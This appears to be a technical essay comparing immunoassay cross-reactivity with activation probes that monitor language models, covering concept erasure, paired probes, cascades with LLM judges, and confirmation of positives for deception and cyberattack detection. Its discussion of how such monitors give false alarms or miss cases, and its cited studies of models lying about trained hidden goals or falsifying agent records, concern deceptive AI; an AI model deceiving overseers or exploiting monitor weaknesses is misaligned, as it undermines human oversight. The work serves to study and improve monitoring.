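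The probes' scores did rise with k, but how consistently depended on how the probe combined the tokens' activations. This was measured with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the score always rises with k and 0 if there is no tendency either way. For probes that averaged over all the tokens, the correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across four models and three topics. For probes that used whichever method had been most accurate on single sentences, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.89. So the best probe for detecting a topic may not be the best for measuring how much of it there is.

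The high correlation is reassuring but not very surprising, because averaging favors it. If sentences are equally long and don't affect one another's activations, a paragraph's average activation is the mean of its sentences' averages, and a linear score rises in equal steps as k increases.

A dilution series is a stricter test than Spearman's correlation, because it checks the size of each step as well as the order. Spearman's correlation would be 1 even if the first topic sentence raised a probe's score by 10 points and the next nine raised it by 0.1 each. *Analytical and Clinical Validation of a Plasma Fibroblast Growth Factor 21 ELISA* diluted samples 2- to 128-fold and multiplied each reading by the dilution factor. The results were 97.3% to 110.8% of the expected concentration, and the assay lost accuracy only at greater dilutions.

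Chemists also check that real samples behave like the prepared ones. *Quantifying Huntingtin Protein in Human Cerebrospinal Fluid* describes a test of this, called parallelism, in which the researchers diluted pooled spinal fluid from healthy people and compared the slope of the readings with that of the standard. The equivalent for a probe would be to compare its readings on the artificial paragraphs with its readings on real paragraphs that people had graded for how much each discusses the topic. Hazenoot and colleagues couldn't do this because their dataset has only yes-or-no labels.

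To measure cross-reactivity, a builder could write paragraphs with no target sentences and increasing numbers of sentences about a related concept, and record how many are needed to reach the probe's threshold. Suppose a probe averages the sentence scores in a ten-sentence paragraph, a neutral sentence scores 0, a target sentence scores 10, and the threshold is 3. Three target sentences are enough to trigger the probe. If a related concept has a cross-reactivity of 50%, each of its sentences scores 5, and six of them trigger the probe. At 25%, even ten would average only 2.5. The builder should also test mixtures, because one target sentence and four related ones at 50% would trigger the probe.

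*Re-assessment of monoclonal antibodies against diclofenac* used this approach for an assay that measures the painkiller diclofenac in environmental water. The researchers added increasing amounts of each cross-reactant to samples with a known diclofenac concentration until the reading was no longer correct. The methyl ester of diclofenac, with a cross-reactivity of 44%, distorted the result above 1 microgram per litre. Another compound had a higher cross-reactivity, 61%, but had no effect until its concentration passed 10 micrograms per litre. The percentages alone would have wrongly suggested that the assay could tolerate less of the second compound than of the first.

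## Can a probe be made to ignore a related concept?

If a probe cross-reacts, its builder can first try better training examples. Balanced examples removed most of the average response to gender in Klein's biographies, and von Klinski and colleagues dealt with obedience in a similar way. But retraining the Mistral lie probe on stories didn't stop it responding to code, and balanced examples don't remove the overlap between directions inside the model. When an antibody binds the wrong molecule, chemists can purify the sample, require a second antibody to bind, or measure the cross-reactant and correct for it. Each of these methods has a counterpart for probes.

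### Subtracting the shared part

Laboratories used to purify hormone samples by extraction before testing them, which made the tests more specific. Modern commercial assays omit this step so that laboratories can test more samples, according to Schilbach and Bidlingmaier. The equivalent step for a probe is to remove the related concept from the activations before applying the probe.

Suppose the builder knows both directions in the two-concept model exactly. Removing v from the activations leaves h − (v·h)v. Reading that along u gives u·h − c(v·h), which is the score of a probe on the original activations with weights

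w = u − cv.

Its response to the related concept is w·v = c − c = 0, so its cross-reactivity is zero. Its response to the target is w·u = 1 − c², which is less than before. The noise also shrinks, because w has length √(1 − c²). If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio goes from 1/σ to

(1 − c²) / (σ√(1 − c²)) = √(1 − c²) / σ.

Klein's cosines between service and food ranged from 0.65 to 0.83. The ratio falls to 0.76 of its original value at a cosine of 0.65, and to 0.56 at 0.83. The table shows how this changes the share of texts the probe flags, with σ = 0.3 and the threshold halfway between the average scores for "neither" and "target only".

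| Text contains | c = 0.65, w = u | c = 0.65, w = u − cv | c = 0.83, w = u | c = 0.83, w = u − cv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 5% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| Related concept only | 69% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| Target only | 95% | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| Both | Nearly 100% | 90% | Nearly 100% | 82% |

The correction greatly reduces false positives on texts that contain only the related concept, but makes the probe somewhat worse on everything else. At c = 0.65, it reduces the overall false positive rate only if more than about 9% of the negatives contain the related concept. With balanced examples and the same noise, minimising squared error left a cross-reactivity of 25% rather than removing it entirely.

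Subtracting several concepts lowers the probe's signal-to-noise ratio more than subtracting one. If ten related concepts lie at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the target, removing all ten cuts the ratio to √(1 − 10 × 0.09), or about 0.32, of its original value.

For zero cross-reactivity with a related concept, w must be at right angles to that concept's true direction, rather than to the other concept's probe. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method for image models that adjusts the directions estimated for correlated concepts, such as "beard" and "necktie", until they are at right angles to each other. This makes sense if the model represents the concepts at right angles. But suppose the true directions have a cosine of 0.65, and a builder starts with a probe along each and turns the two apart by equal amounts until they are at right angles.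 Each probe will still have a cross-reactivity of 37% with the other's concept.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

In practice, builders have to estimate v. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The builder trains a linear classifier to detect the unwanted concept, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from the activations, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. One round usually isn't enough, because several directions can each partly reveal the concept.

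Many rounds may not be enough either. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied 32 rounds to activations that indicate whether a model's answer is correct. Classifiers could still detect correctness with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. Another method, which searches directly for the most damaging projection, lowered the AUROC to about 0.5 for all five models.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact solution. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average activations. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier's average error is at least as large as it would be if every text's activations were replaced by the average for its group. If the two averages are identical, the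 classifier would then give every text the same output, which is a constant guess.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction. To erase 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection based on group averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

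The guarantee applies to averages rather than individual texts, and it holds exactly only for the texts used to calculate those averages. This is narrower than the phrase "perfect linear concept erasure" in the paper's title might suggest. Suppose that, after erasure, the related concept raises a probe's score by 1 in half of texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average is unchanged, so the guarantee holds, but a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag about half of the texts that contain only the related concept.

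A non-linear classifier could also detect the concept in that example by squaring the score. Non-linear classifiers can detect erased concepts in real activations too. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of faces. On new photographs, linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attributes, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. So erasing a concept with LEACE before training a non-linear probe does little to stop the probe from responding to that concept.

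In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to close this gap. They train one network to compress the activations into a form that is statistically independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the original activations from that form plus the concept's label. If the second network succeeds perfectly, the first has removed the concept and nothing else. But their proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Related concepts often violate that assumption because many of them tend to occur with the target. In the paper's simulations, small violations did little damage.

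### Erasure with correlated examples

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a classifier for the unwanted concept is a poor guide to what to remove. Suppose the model represents the target and the unwanted concept separately, and the unwanted concept's activations alone are enough to detect it perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier trained to maximise the margin between examples with and without the unwanted concept may still put weight on the target's activations, if these help separate the examples closest to the boundary. Projecting out the classifier's direction then damages the model's representation of the target.

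A good removal method should leave a classifier alone if it doesn't use the unwanted concept. One test of this used a classifier that detected number words, with sentence length as the unwanted concept. Repeated nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, and did so faster when the two labels were more strongly correlated. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, because the removal had already made the classifier depend on length by the time its accuracy began to drop. At that point, when the labels agreed in 80% of examples, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

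LEACE avoids the damage from dozens of unnecessary projections, but not the damage from correlation. In the two-concept model, if T and N agree in a share ρ of the texts and each occurs in half of them, the average difference between texts with and without the related concept is v + (2ρ − 1)u. LEACE makes every linear score ignore that difference, so w·v + (2ρ − 1)(w·u) = 0, and therefore

cross-reactivity = −(2ρ − 1).

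At ρ = 0.9, every linear probe that still responds to the target after the erasure has a cross-reactivity of −80%, even if it was perfectly specific before. When both concepts are present, the related concept therefore cancels most of the probe's response to the target.

He and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict and show it in chest X-rays. Their target was pneumothorax, a collection of air around the lung, and the unwanted concept was the chest tube that doctors use to drain it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Before erasure, the probe's AUROC was 0.063 higher for pneumothorax with a tube than for pneumothorax without one. Afterwards, it was 0.194 lower, the overcorrection that the formula predicts.

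Their remedy is to calculate the difference a tube makes separately for images with and without pneumothorax, then remove both differences. In the two-concept model, both differences equal v, so cross-reactivity is zero. On the X-rays, this version restored the AUROC to 0.865, and a tube made pneumothorax only slightly easier to detect. Klein's erased probes used the same idea, and they lowered cross-reactivity but did not always eliminate it.

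The method needs enough examples in which only one of the two concepts is present. Only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without pneumothorax, and He and colleagues had about 100 of them to estimate each direction in 768 dimensions. After erasure, a linear classifier given the diagnosis still detected the tube in new images with an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.82. The method's advantage over ordinary LEACE also depends on a strong correlation between the concepts. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

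Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a different way to address collateral damage. Their projection erases a concept in the same sense as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the activations and the target unchanged. This can help if the classifier that reads the activations is already fixed. But they prove that it makes no difference to a linear probe trained afterwards without a penalty on its weights, because such a probe gives the same predictions after any projection that removes the same direction. He and colleagues found almost no difference from LEACE in practice.

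Estimating the two directions together is more promising. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) does this, but it requires them to be at right angles, which would be wrong for service and food. Kumar and colleagues recommend using pairs of texts in which only the unwanted concept differs. The average difference within such pairs is v, however strongly the two concepts are correlated in ordinary text. This again depends on the edits changing only the unwanted concept, because the builder will also remove anything else they consistently change.

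Kumar and colleagues' criticism is convincing when directions are estimated from correlated examples, but it doesn't rule out erasure that uses clean pairs or separate estimates for each target class.

### Requiring two probes to agree

Many hormone tests are sandwich assays, which require two antibodies to bind at different epitopes. A molecule that shares only one of these epitopes with the analyte doesn't trigger the test, but a closely related molecule may have both. Schilbach and Bidlingmaier credit this design with part of the improvement in hormone tests.

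A builder can likewise flag a text only if two probes both exceed their thresholds. Averaging the scores wouldn't have the same effect, since the average of two linear probes is just another linear probe, with a cross-reactivity somewhere between theirs. If each probe has a false positive rate p, and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate at which both are wrong is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two probes each have a 5% false positive rate and a statement is flagged only when both fire, the combined false positive rate is 0.25% if their errors are independent, 2.6% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 5% if they always make the same mistakes. Requiring both to fire also reduces sensitivity. Two probes that each catch 90% of lies will together catch only 81% if their misses are independent.

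*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) combines detectors at different layers of a model by having them vote on whether a text contains a malicious instruction. It shows mathematically that false alarms fall exponentially as the number of layers grows, provided that the detectors' errors are roughly independent. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that layers far apart often capture different features. Many errors may be independent, but a related concept that the model represents at every layer could mislead all the detectors at once.

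Even separate models make many of the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and by one measure the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Probes that read the same model have even more in common.

Different weights aren't good evidence of different errors either. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes ten probes, each trained on a different set of 500 comments. Their average cosine was only 0.25, which the paper presents as a sign that combining them would make detection more robust. But suppose each probe's weights are u + 0.8v plus a random part, with u and v at right angles. If the random parts are unrelated and make up three-quarters of each probe's squared length, the cosine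 between any two probes is 0.25, and each has a cross-reactivity of 80%. Requiring the probes to agree would filter out errors caused by the random parts, but not those caused by the related concept.

Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes. Counting a response as deceptive only when both probes flagged it would have achieved little on the sarcastic responses, but it would have helped on the medieval peasant responses. Each probe flagged at least 87% of the sarcastic responses, so at least 74% must have been flagged by both. On the medieval peasant responses, one probe flagged 96% and the other 4%, so at most 4% would have been flagged by both.

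So a builder should compare the probes' results on the panel and choose two that don't cross-react with the same concepts. One way to find such a pair is to split the target into parts, as a sandwich assay uses separate epitopes. For lies, one probe could detect statements that the model believes are false, and another could detect attempts to convince the user. Fiction should trigger only the first probe and honest persuasion only the second, so requiring both to fire would exclude them. It would also exclude Mr Bronston's misleading but true reply, so this design is suited to detecting lies rather than deception in general.

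### Measuring the mixture

Chemists can also use cross-reactivity instead of trying to eliminate it. In *Immunoassay of cross-reacting analytes*, Jones, Wortberg and colleagues (1997) considered how to identify and measure compounds from a large family that all bind similar antibodies. If several antibodies respond to each compound in different proportions, chemists can use the pattern of readings to work out what is in the sample. Jones and colleagues concluded that carefully chosen antibodies and suitable statistics could turn cross-reactivity into an advantage.

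The simplest version for probes uses two probes and two concepts. Suppose the first probe has a cross-reactivity of 60% with the second concept, and the second probe has one of 30% with the first. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each concept in a text, and a score of 1 is what one unit of a probe's own target produces, the responses form the matrix

[[1, 0.6], [0.3, 1]].

A text then scores 0.9 on the first probe and 1.2 on the second, so

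x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 0.9

0.3x₁ + x₂ = 1.2.

The solution is x₁ = 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, and x₂ = 0.93/0.82, or about 1.13. The second concept contributed 0.68 of the first probe's score of 0.9, which had looked like strong evidence for the first concept.

For linear probes, solving for both amounts is equivalent to subtraction. The estimate of x₁, (s₁ − 0.6s₂)/0.82, is the score of a linear probe that doesn't respond to the second concept. If the original probes have directions u and v, the new probe is a rescaled u − cv, so it has the same signal-to-noise ratio as u − cv. Solving for both amounts also shows the user how much of the related concept is present.

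The method works badly if the two probes respond to the concepts in nearly the same proportions. In the example, independent noise of 0.1 in each score produces an error of about 0.14 in x₁. If both cross-reactivities were 95%, the error would be about 1.4, larger than the effect of the concept.

The matrix also has to be accurate. If the first probe's true cross-reactivity were 50% instead of 60%, x₁ would be 0.35, and if it were 70%, x₁ would be 0.08. Klein's figures for restaurant reviews shifted by more than ten percentage points depending on which edits were included, so a builder should treat a small amount calculated from the matrix with caution.

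Solving the equations assumes that responses add up. In competitive immunoassays they don't, because cross-reactivity can change with concentration, and chemists have to account for this nonlinearity. A linear probe's responses add up as long as the concepts add up in the activations. Mueller and colleagues found nearly additive steering effects, which is encouraging, but they come from simple concepts such as tense and sentiment. Sarcasm may not be additive, because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

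The list of concepts must also be complete. Suppose a text contains neither of the two concepts but does contain a third, which raises the first probe's score by 0.8 and the second's by 0.1. The equations give x₁ = 0.90 and x₂ = −0.17, so the text appears to contain a lot of the first concept. The negative amount suggests an error, but another unlisted concept might produce two plausible positive numbers. A third probe would help, because two concepts usually can't account for all three scores when an unlisted concept is present. The builder would then know that the list was incomplete, but not which concept was missing.

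## How is a positive result confirmed?

Subtraction, erasure and paired probes all leave some false positives. Drug-testing laboratories have the same problem with immunoassays, so they treat a positive result as provisional and test the sample again by a different method. How much the second test helps depends on how rare the target is and on whether the two tests are wrong on the same samples.

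### Why most positives can be wrong

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is real, and a test has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 cases, the test flags 95 of the 100 real ones. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 positives, about 9%, are right. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

If 1 case in 10 were real, the same test would be right in about 91% of its positives. The calculation is simplest in odds:

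odds after a positive = odds before × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

For this test the multiplier is 95, so a positive result raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10.5, a probability of about 9%. A second positive from an independent, equally accurate test multiplies the odds by 95 again, to about 9:1, or 90%. In the 100,000 cases, the second test would flag about 90 of the 95 true positives and 10 of the 999 false ones.

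As with paired probes, this works only if the two tests' errors are independent, and a shared cross-reactant makes them overlap. Suppose 100 of the 999 false-positive samples contain a substance that triggers both tests. The second test flags all 100 and about 8 of the others, so the predictive value is about 45% instead of 90%. If all 999 contain the substance, the second test removes none of them, and a second positive provides no further evidence.

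A probe with an excellent AUROC can still have a low predictive value. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification in records of AI agents' work. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Each positive was weaker evidence at the stricter threshold, because the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate fell from about 28 to 19.

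If 1 record in 1,000 contained falsification, the predictive value would be below 3% even at the better threshold. Even that estimate is too high, because the 2% false-positive rate applies to single turns. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a record, and honest turns trigger the probe independently, the probe would flag about a third of honest 20-turn records.

### Confirmation in federal drug testing

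The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the procedure for testing federal employees in its *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023). A laboratory first runs a cheap test, usually an immunoassay. If the result is negative, drug testing stops. If it is positive, the laboratory takes a fresh portion of the urine and runs a confirmatory test, which must use mass spectrometry or an equivalent method.

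Mass spectrometry identifies molecules by the masses of their charged fragments, usually after a separate step has sorted the compounds in the sample. An antibody responds to part of a molecule's surface, so the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. For example, the antibiotic ofloxacin can trigger an opiate immunoassay, but mass spectrometry can distinguish it from morphine because its molecules are about a quarter heavier. Morphine and hydromorphone have the same mass, however, so the laboratory has to separate them first.

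HHS also lets laboratories run a second initial test "with different specificity, to rule out cross-reacting compounds". This is the same idea as choosing two probes that don't cross-react with the same concepts.

A medical review officer, who must be a licensed physician, then contacts the employee about any confirmed positive to determine whether there is a legitimate medical reason for it. If the employee has a valid prescription for the drug, the officer reports the result as negative, even though the laboratory correctly found the drug in the urine. Poppy seeds and other people's marijuana smoke don't count as explanations.

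To check the laboratories, agencies must also send them blind samples under fictitious names. These must equal at least 3% of the real samples, up to 400 a year, and about three-quarters of them contain no drug. A probe's operator could similarly mix texts with known labels into the traffic that reviewers see.

Confirmation is affordable because few samples need it. HHS (2025) puts the cost of a fentanyl immunoassay at $0.23 to $5 and that of a confirmatory test at $8 to $25. On average, confirmatory testing adds only about 1.5 to 12.5 cents per submitted sample.

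HHS's figures also illustrate how the predictive value of a positive screen depends on how common the drug is. In one study of patients in pain care, 443 of 6,441 oral fluid samples screened positive for fentanyl, and mass spectrometry confirmed 436 of them, or 98.4%. The other seven were false positives, a rate of about 0.12% among the roughly 6,000 samples without the drug. In a workforce where 0.2% of samples contained fentanyl, the same error rate would mean that about 0.32% of samples screened positive, and the predictive value would fall to about 63%. This rough calculation is consistent with what HHS expects for federal urine samples, which is that 0.27% to 0.37% will screen positive for fentanyl and 0.1% to 0.3% will be confirmed.

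### A rule that requires cross-reactivity

Confirmation can't identify a drug user whom the first test missed. HHS therefore requires urine immunoassays for fentanyl to have some cross-reactivity with norfentanyl, which the body makes from fentanyl. In one study of workplace urine samples, the norfentanyl concentration was typically 5.5 times the fentanyl concentration.

HHS first proposed making both fentanyl and norfentanyl targets of the initial test. Under its rule for grouped drugs, an immunoassay calibrated to one would then have needed at least 80% cross-reactivity with the other. Commenters objected that no FDA-cleared immunoassay could do this, and HHS knew of only one fentanyl assay with even 5% to 7%. In the end, HHS made fentanyl the only initial target, with a cutoff of 1 ng/mL, and required at least 5% cross-reactivity with norfentanyl. The rule took effect on 7 July 2025, and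 HHS's annual notice for 2026 left it in force.

At 5%, urine that contained only norfentanyl would need 20 ng/mL of it to test positive. The requirement matters more for samples near the cutoff. One with 0.8 ng/mL of fentanyl and 4.4 ng/mL of norfentanyl would read

0.8 + 0.05 × 4.4 = 1.02 ng/mL

and go on to mass spectrometry, which measures the two compounds separately and would confirm the norfentanyl. Without cross-reactivity, the sample would read 0.8 ng/mL and the laboratory would report it as negative. A less specific first test does little harm when a specific one follows it.

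### False alarms from the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested something similar for AI, with a probe that takes little compute as the first test and a language model as the second. Their cyberattack probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. The probe they selected for further experiments passes each token's activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. This stops a long harmless passage from diluting the effect of a short harmful one on the score. One baseline was a plain linear probe, which averages over the whole prompt. They also asked Gemini models to classify the prompts.

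The table shows how often three of these classifiers flagged harmless prompts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | Harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% (0.6–0.8%) | 6.71% (3.7–11.9%) |
| Linear probe | 1.05% (0.9–1.2%) | 11.41% (7.2–17.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.25% (0.2–0.3%) | 14.09% (9.4–20.6%) |

The intervals in the first column are narrow because the test set had 33,132 ordinary prompts, though all of them were about coding. Kramár and colleagues don't say how many security questions they used. But almost all the rates they report for that set are whole multiples of 1/149, so it probably had 149 questions, of which the selected probe flagged 10 and the linear probe 17. The two probes' intervals overlap, but both probes were tested on the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison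 might still show a real difference.

Both probes flagged security questions roughly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. If harmless security questions made up 5% of harmless traffic and ordinary prompts the rest, the selected probe's false alarms would be

0.05 × 6.71% = 0.34% of traffic from security questions

0.95 × 0.7% = 0.67% of traffic from ordinary prompts.

Security questions would therefore cause about a third of the false alarms. Given the confidence interval for their rate, the true share could range from about a fifth to nearly a half.

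In this example, the overall false positive rate is about 1%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the probe caught 90% of attacks, only about 8% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

### What the error weights do

Kramár and colleagues wanted their probe almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but considered it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally. They chose the probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counted as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on security questions.

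The weight of 2 did not affect the thresholds, though, because the validation data used to set them contained no harmless security questions. It affected only the later comparison between classifiers on the test data. A builder who wants the threshold to limit false alarms on a related concept has to include examples of that concept in the validation data.

Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 for missed attacks. The selected type of probe then flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts and 2.01% of security questions, but it missed many more attacks. If security questions made up 5% of traffic, they would still cause about a third of the false alarms. The stricter threshold reduced both false-alarm rates by about the same factor, so it didn't make the probe better at distinguishing security questions from attacks.

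### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. The language model decides the cases in between.

The search for good thresholds starts with every prompt going to the language model. The probe then takes over prompts from both ends of the score range, each time from the end where this adds the least error per call saved. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. At the point of lowest error, it sent either 8% or about 3% of prompts to Flash (the paper gives both figures). The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

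A cascade like this retests different cases than drug testing does. In drug testing, a federal laboratory runs a confirmatory test on every positive and no negatives. The cascade gives borderline negatives a second test, so it can catch some attacks that the probe alone would miss. But it flags the highest-scoring prompts without confirmation, and those could include a harmless security question.

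The language model is also a poor substitute for mass spectrometry. Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions, twice as many as the probe. Suppose an operator followed the drug-testing design and used Flash to check every prompt that the probe flagged. The probe probably flagged 10 of the harmless security questions. Flash would also flag one or two of these if the two classifiers' errors were independent, and all 10 if the errors overlapped completely. Kramár and colleagues don't report the overlap, but there is reason to expect some because the probe reads Flash's activations.

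Sending more prompts to the language model eventually raised the cascade's error rate, because the probe was sometimes right where the language model was wrong. If the language model were a reference method, every extra case it decided could only reduce the error. The study's actual reference was a set of labels, which for the short security questions came from cybersecurity experts. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their labels are wrong, but experts can at least read a request and judge what it asks for.

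### What could confirm deception?

Deception is harder to confirm because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, which a reader can't see in the text. There is no agreed reference method. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, come closest by setting intent aside. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and accept any of three kinds of evidence about the model's beliefs.

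| Evidence of belief | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation contains clear evidence | A log shows that a test failed, and the model says it passed | The model may have overlooked the log |
| The model answers differently without pressure to lie | It admits a product's fault once the instruction to sell is gone | The change of prompt may also change the belief |
| Training must have taught the model the fact | Researchers gave it a hidden goal, which it denies | The training may not have worked as intended |

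The first kind is most like mass spectrometry, because a log is independent of the model's activations. An operator can also check the log for a real case in deployment. But an operator can establish from it only that the statement was false and that the correct information was available, which is also true of some honest mistakes.

Smith and colleagues show why the second kind can mislead. They told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the instructions may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, calling itself Qwen was not a lie, even though it would have given a different answer without the instructions. Prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, were much easier to override. With those prompts, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again when the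 researchers told it to stop role-playing.

The third kind of evidence allows a test much like a knockout experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so its denials were lies while the other model's were true. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a 3% false positive rate. A judge who saw only the text could not have done this. However, the probe might be responding to the presence of the goal rather than to the lie about it. Testing the same models on honest admissions would help to separate these two explanations.

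Smith and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume a model believes what they trained it to believe, especially if the fact is implausible. The method also can't confirm an alarm from a deployed model, because nobody knows in advance which hidden goals it has, if any.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes confirm a positive probe result. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues regard the label as generally unambiguous. But a model can deceive without writing down a plan, so the absence of one doesn't show that the positive was false. Mass spectrometry can both confirm a positive immunoassay result and rule one out. Researchers who confirm only the cases with a written plan also can't find out whether their probe detects deception without one.

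Human readers can also check a positive result. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers independently labelled 100 responses by AI models to software tasks. They agreed on 92% of the responses in one category and 90% in the other, and a third researcher settled the rest. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since the same passage could mislead both readers. But even an imperfect reader is useful if their errors are independent of the probe's. Such a reader, if they recognised 95% of lies and mistook 5% of honest statements for lies, would raise the predictive value of a positive result from 9% to about 64%.

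Researchers often have a language model judge whether a positive result is correct. In the judge's instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a verdict of "none" means only that there was insufficient evidence of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. They checked the labels against the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5, so their estimate would miss any mistake that Fable 5 shares with the original labels.

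Research on human liars has the same difficulty. The meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) finds that studies in this field rarely establish rigorously who was lying. It estimates that unverifiable labels may inflate a detector's reported accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. A probe could likewise score better against weak labels than against the truth.

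An operator can still divide the work as HHS does. One check would compare a flagged statement with logs and other records to see whether it was false and whether the model had the correct information. A person would then read the conversation for a legitimate explanation, such as a user's request for a story, much as the medical review officer looks for a prescription. This could confirm many lies about recorded facts, but it would not settle a case like Mr Bronston's, whose reply was true, or one in which a model denies having a goal that appears in no record.

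## Can a probe's specificity be certified?

Checking alarms against logs and conversations only helps after a probe has fired. Someone deciding whether to install the probe would like a guarantee beforehand, and it could take any of three forms:

- The probe rarely fires on the related concepts in a given list.
- The probe rarely fires on any related concept.
- The probe measures its target and nothing else.

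A probe's builder can use ordinary statistics to support the claim that the probe distinguishes its target from a list of tested concepts. Extending that claim to every related concept requires an assumption about untested concepts. Experiments can therefore refute, but not prove, the claim that a probe measures only its target.

### How many clean examples are enough?

Suppose a probe flags none of n independent texts that contain honest mistakes. If its true false positive rate on such texts is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

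p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. Gao uses the same formula, solved for n, to find how many harmless cases a builder needs before setting an alarm threshold at all:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Upper bound on the false positive rate | Clean texts for one concept | Clean texts for each of 50 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
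| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The last column is larger because 50 tests give a bad probe 50 chances to pass one by luck. If the true rate were exactly 1% for every concept, each would have about a 5% chance of a clean result in 299 texts, and the chance of at least one clean result would be about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 50 concepts, which leaves 0.1% for each. A 1% bound on all of them at once then requires 688 clean texts per concept, or 34,400 in total.

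Requiring zero false positives would reject good probes. A probe with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% on every concept would flag about 34 of those 34,400 texts. A builder can allow for a few errors by testing more texts. For a single concept, one false positive in 473 texts or two in 628 also gives a 1% bound. But the builder has to choose the number of texts in advance, because adding texts until the result looks good enough would invalidate the bound.

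A probe that never fires would pass all of these tests, so the builder also has to report how many real positives the probe catches. By the same formula, if the probe catches all of 59 new lies, its sensitivity on lies of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

### Independent texts from the right source

The formula counts independent texts, and language models can easily produce hundreds of texts that aren't. Suppose a builder has 30 versions of each of ten stories, and the results for two versions of the same story have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula from survey sampling, these 300 texts are worth only

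300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

independent ones. The upper bound is then about 14% instead of 1%.

Gao had this problem when monitoring an AI agent that carried out tasks in business software. The monitor produced 2,237 scores on the test set, but they came from repeated attempts at a small number of tasks. The separate data for setting the threshold contained safe attempts at only 23 independent tasks, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% bound. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

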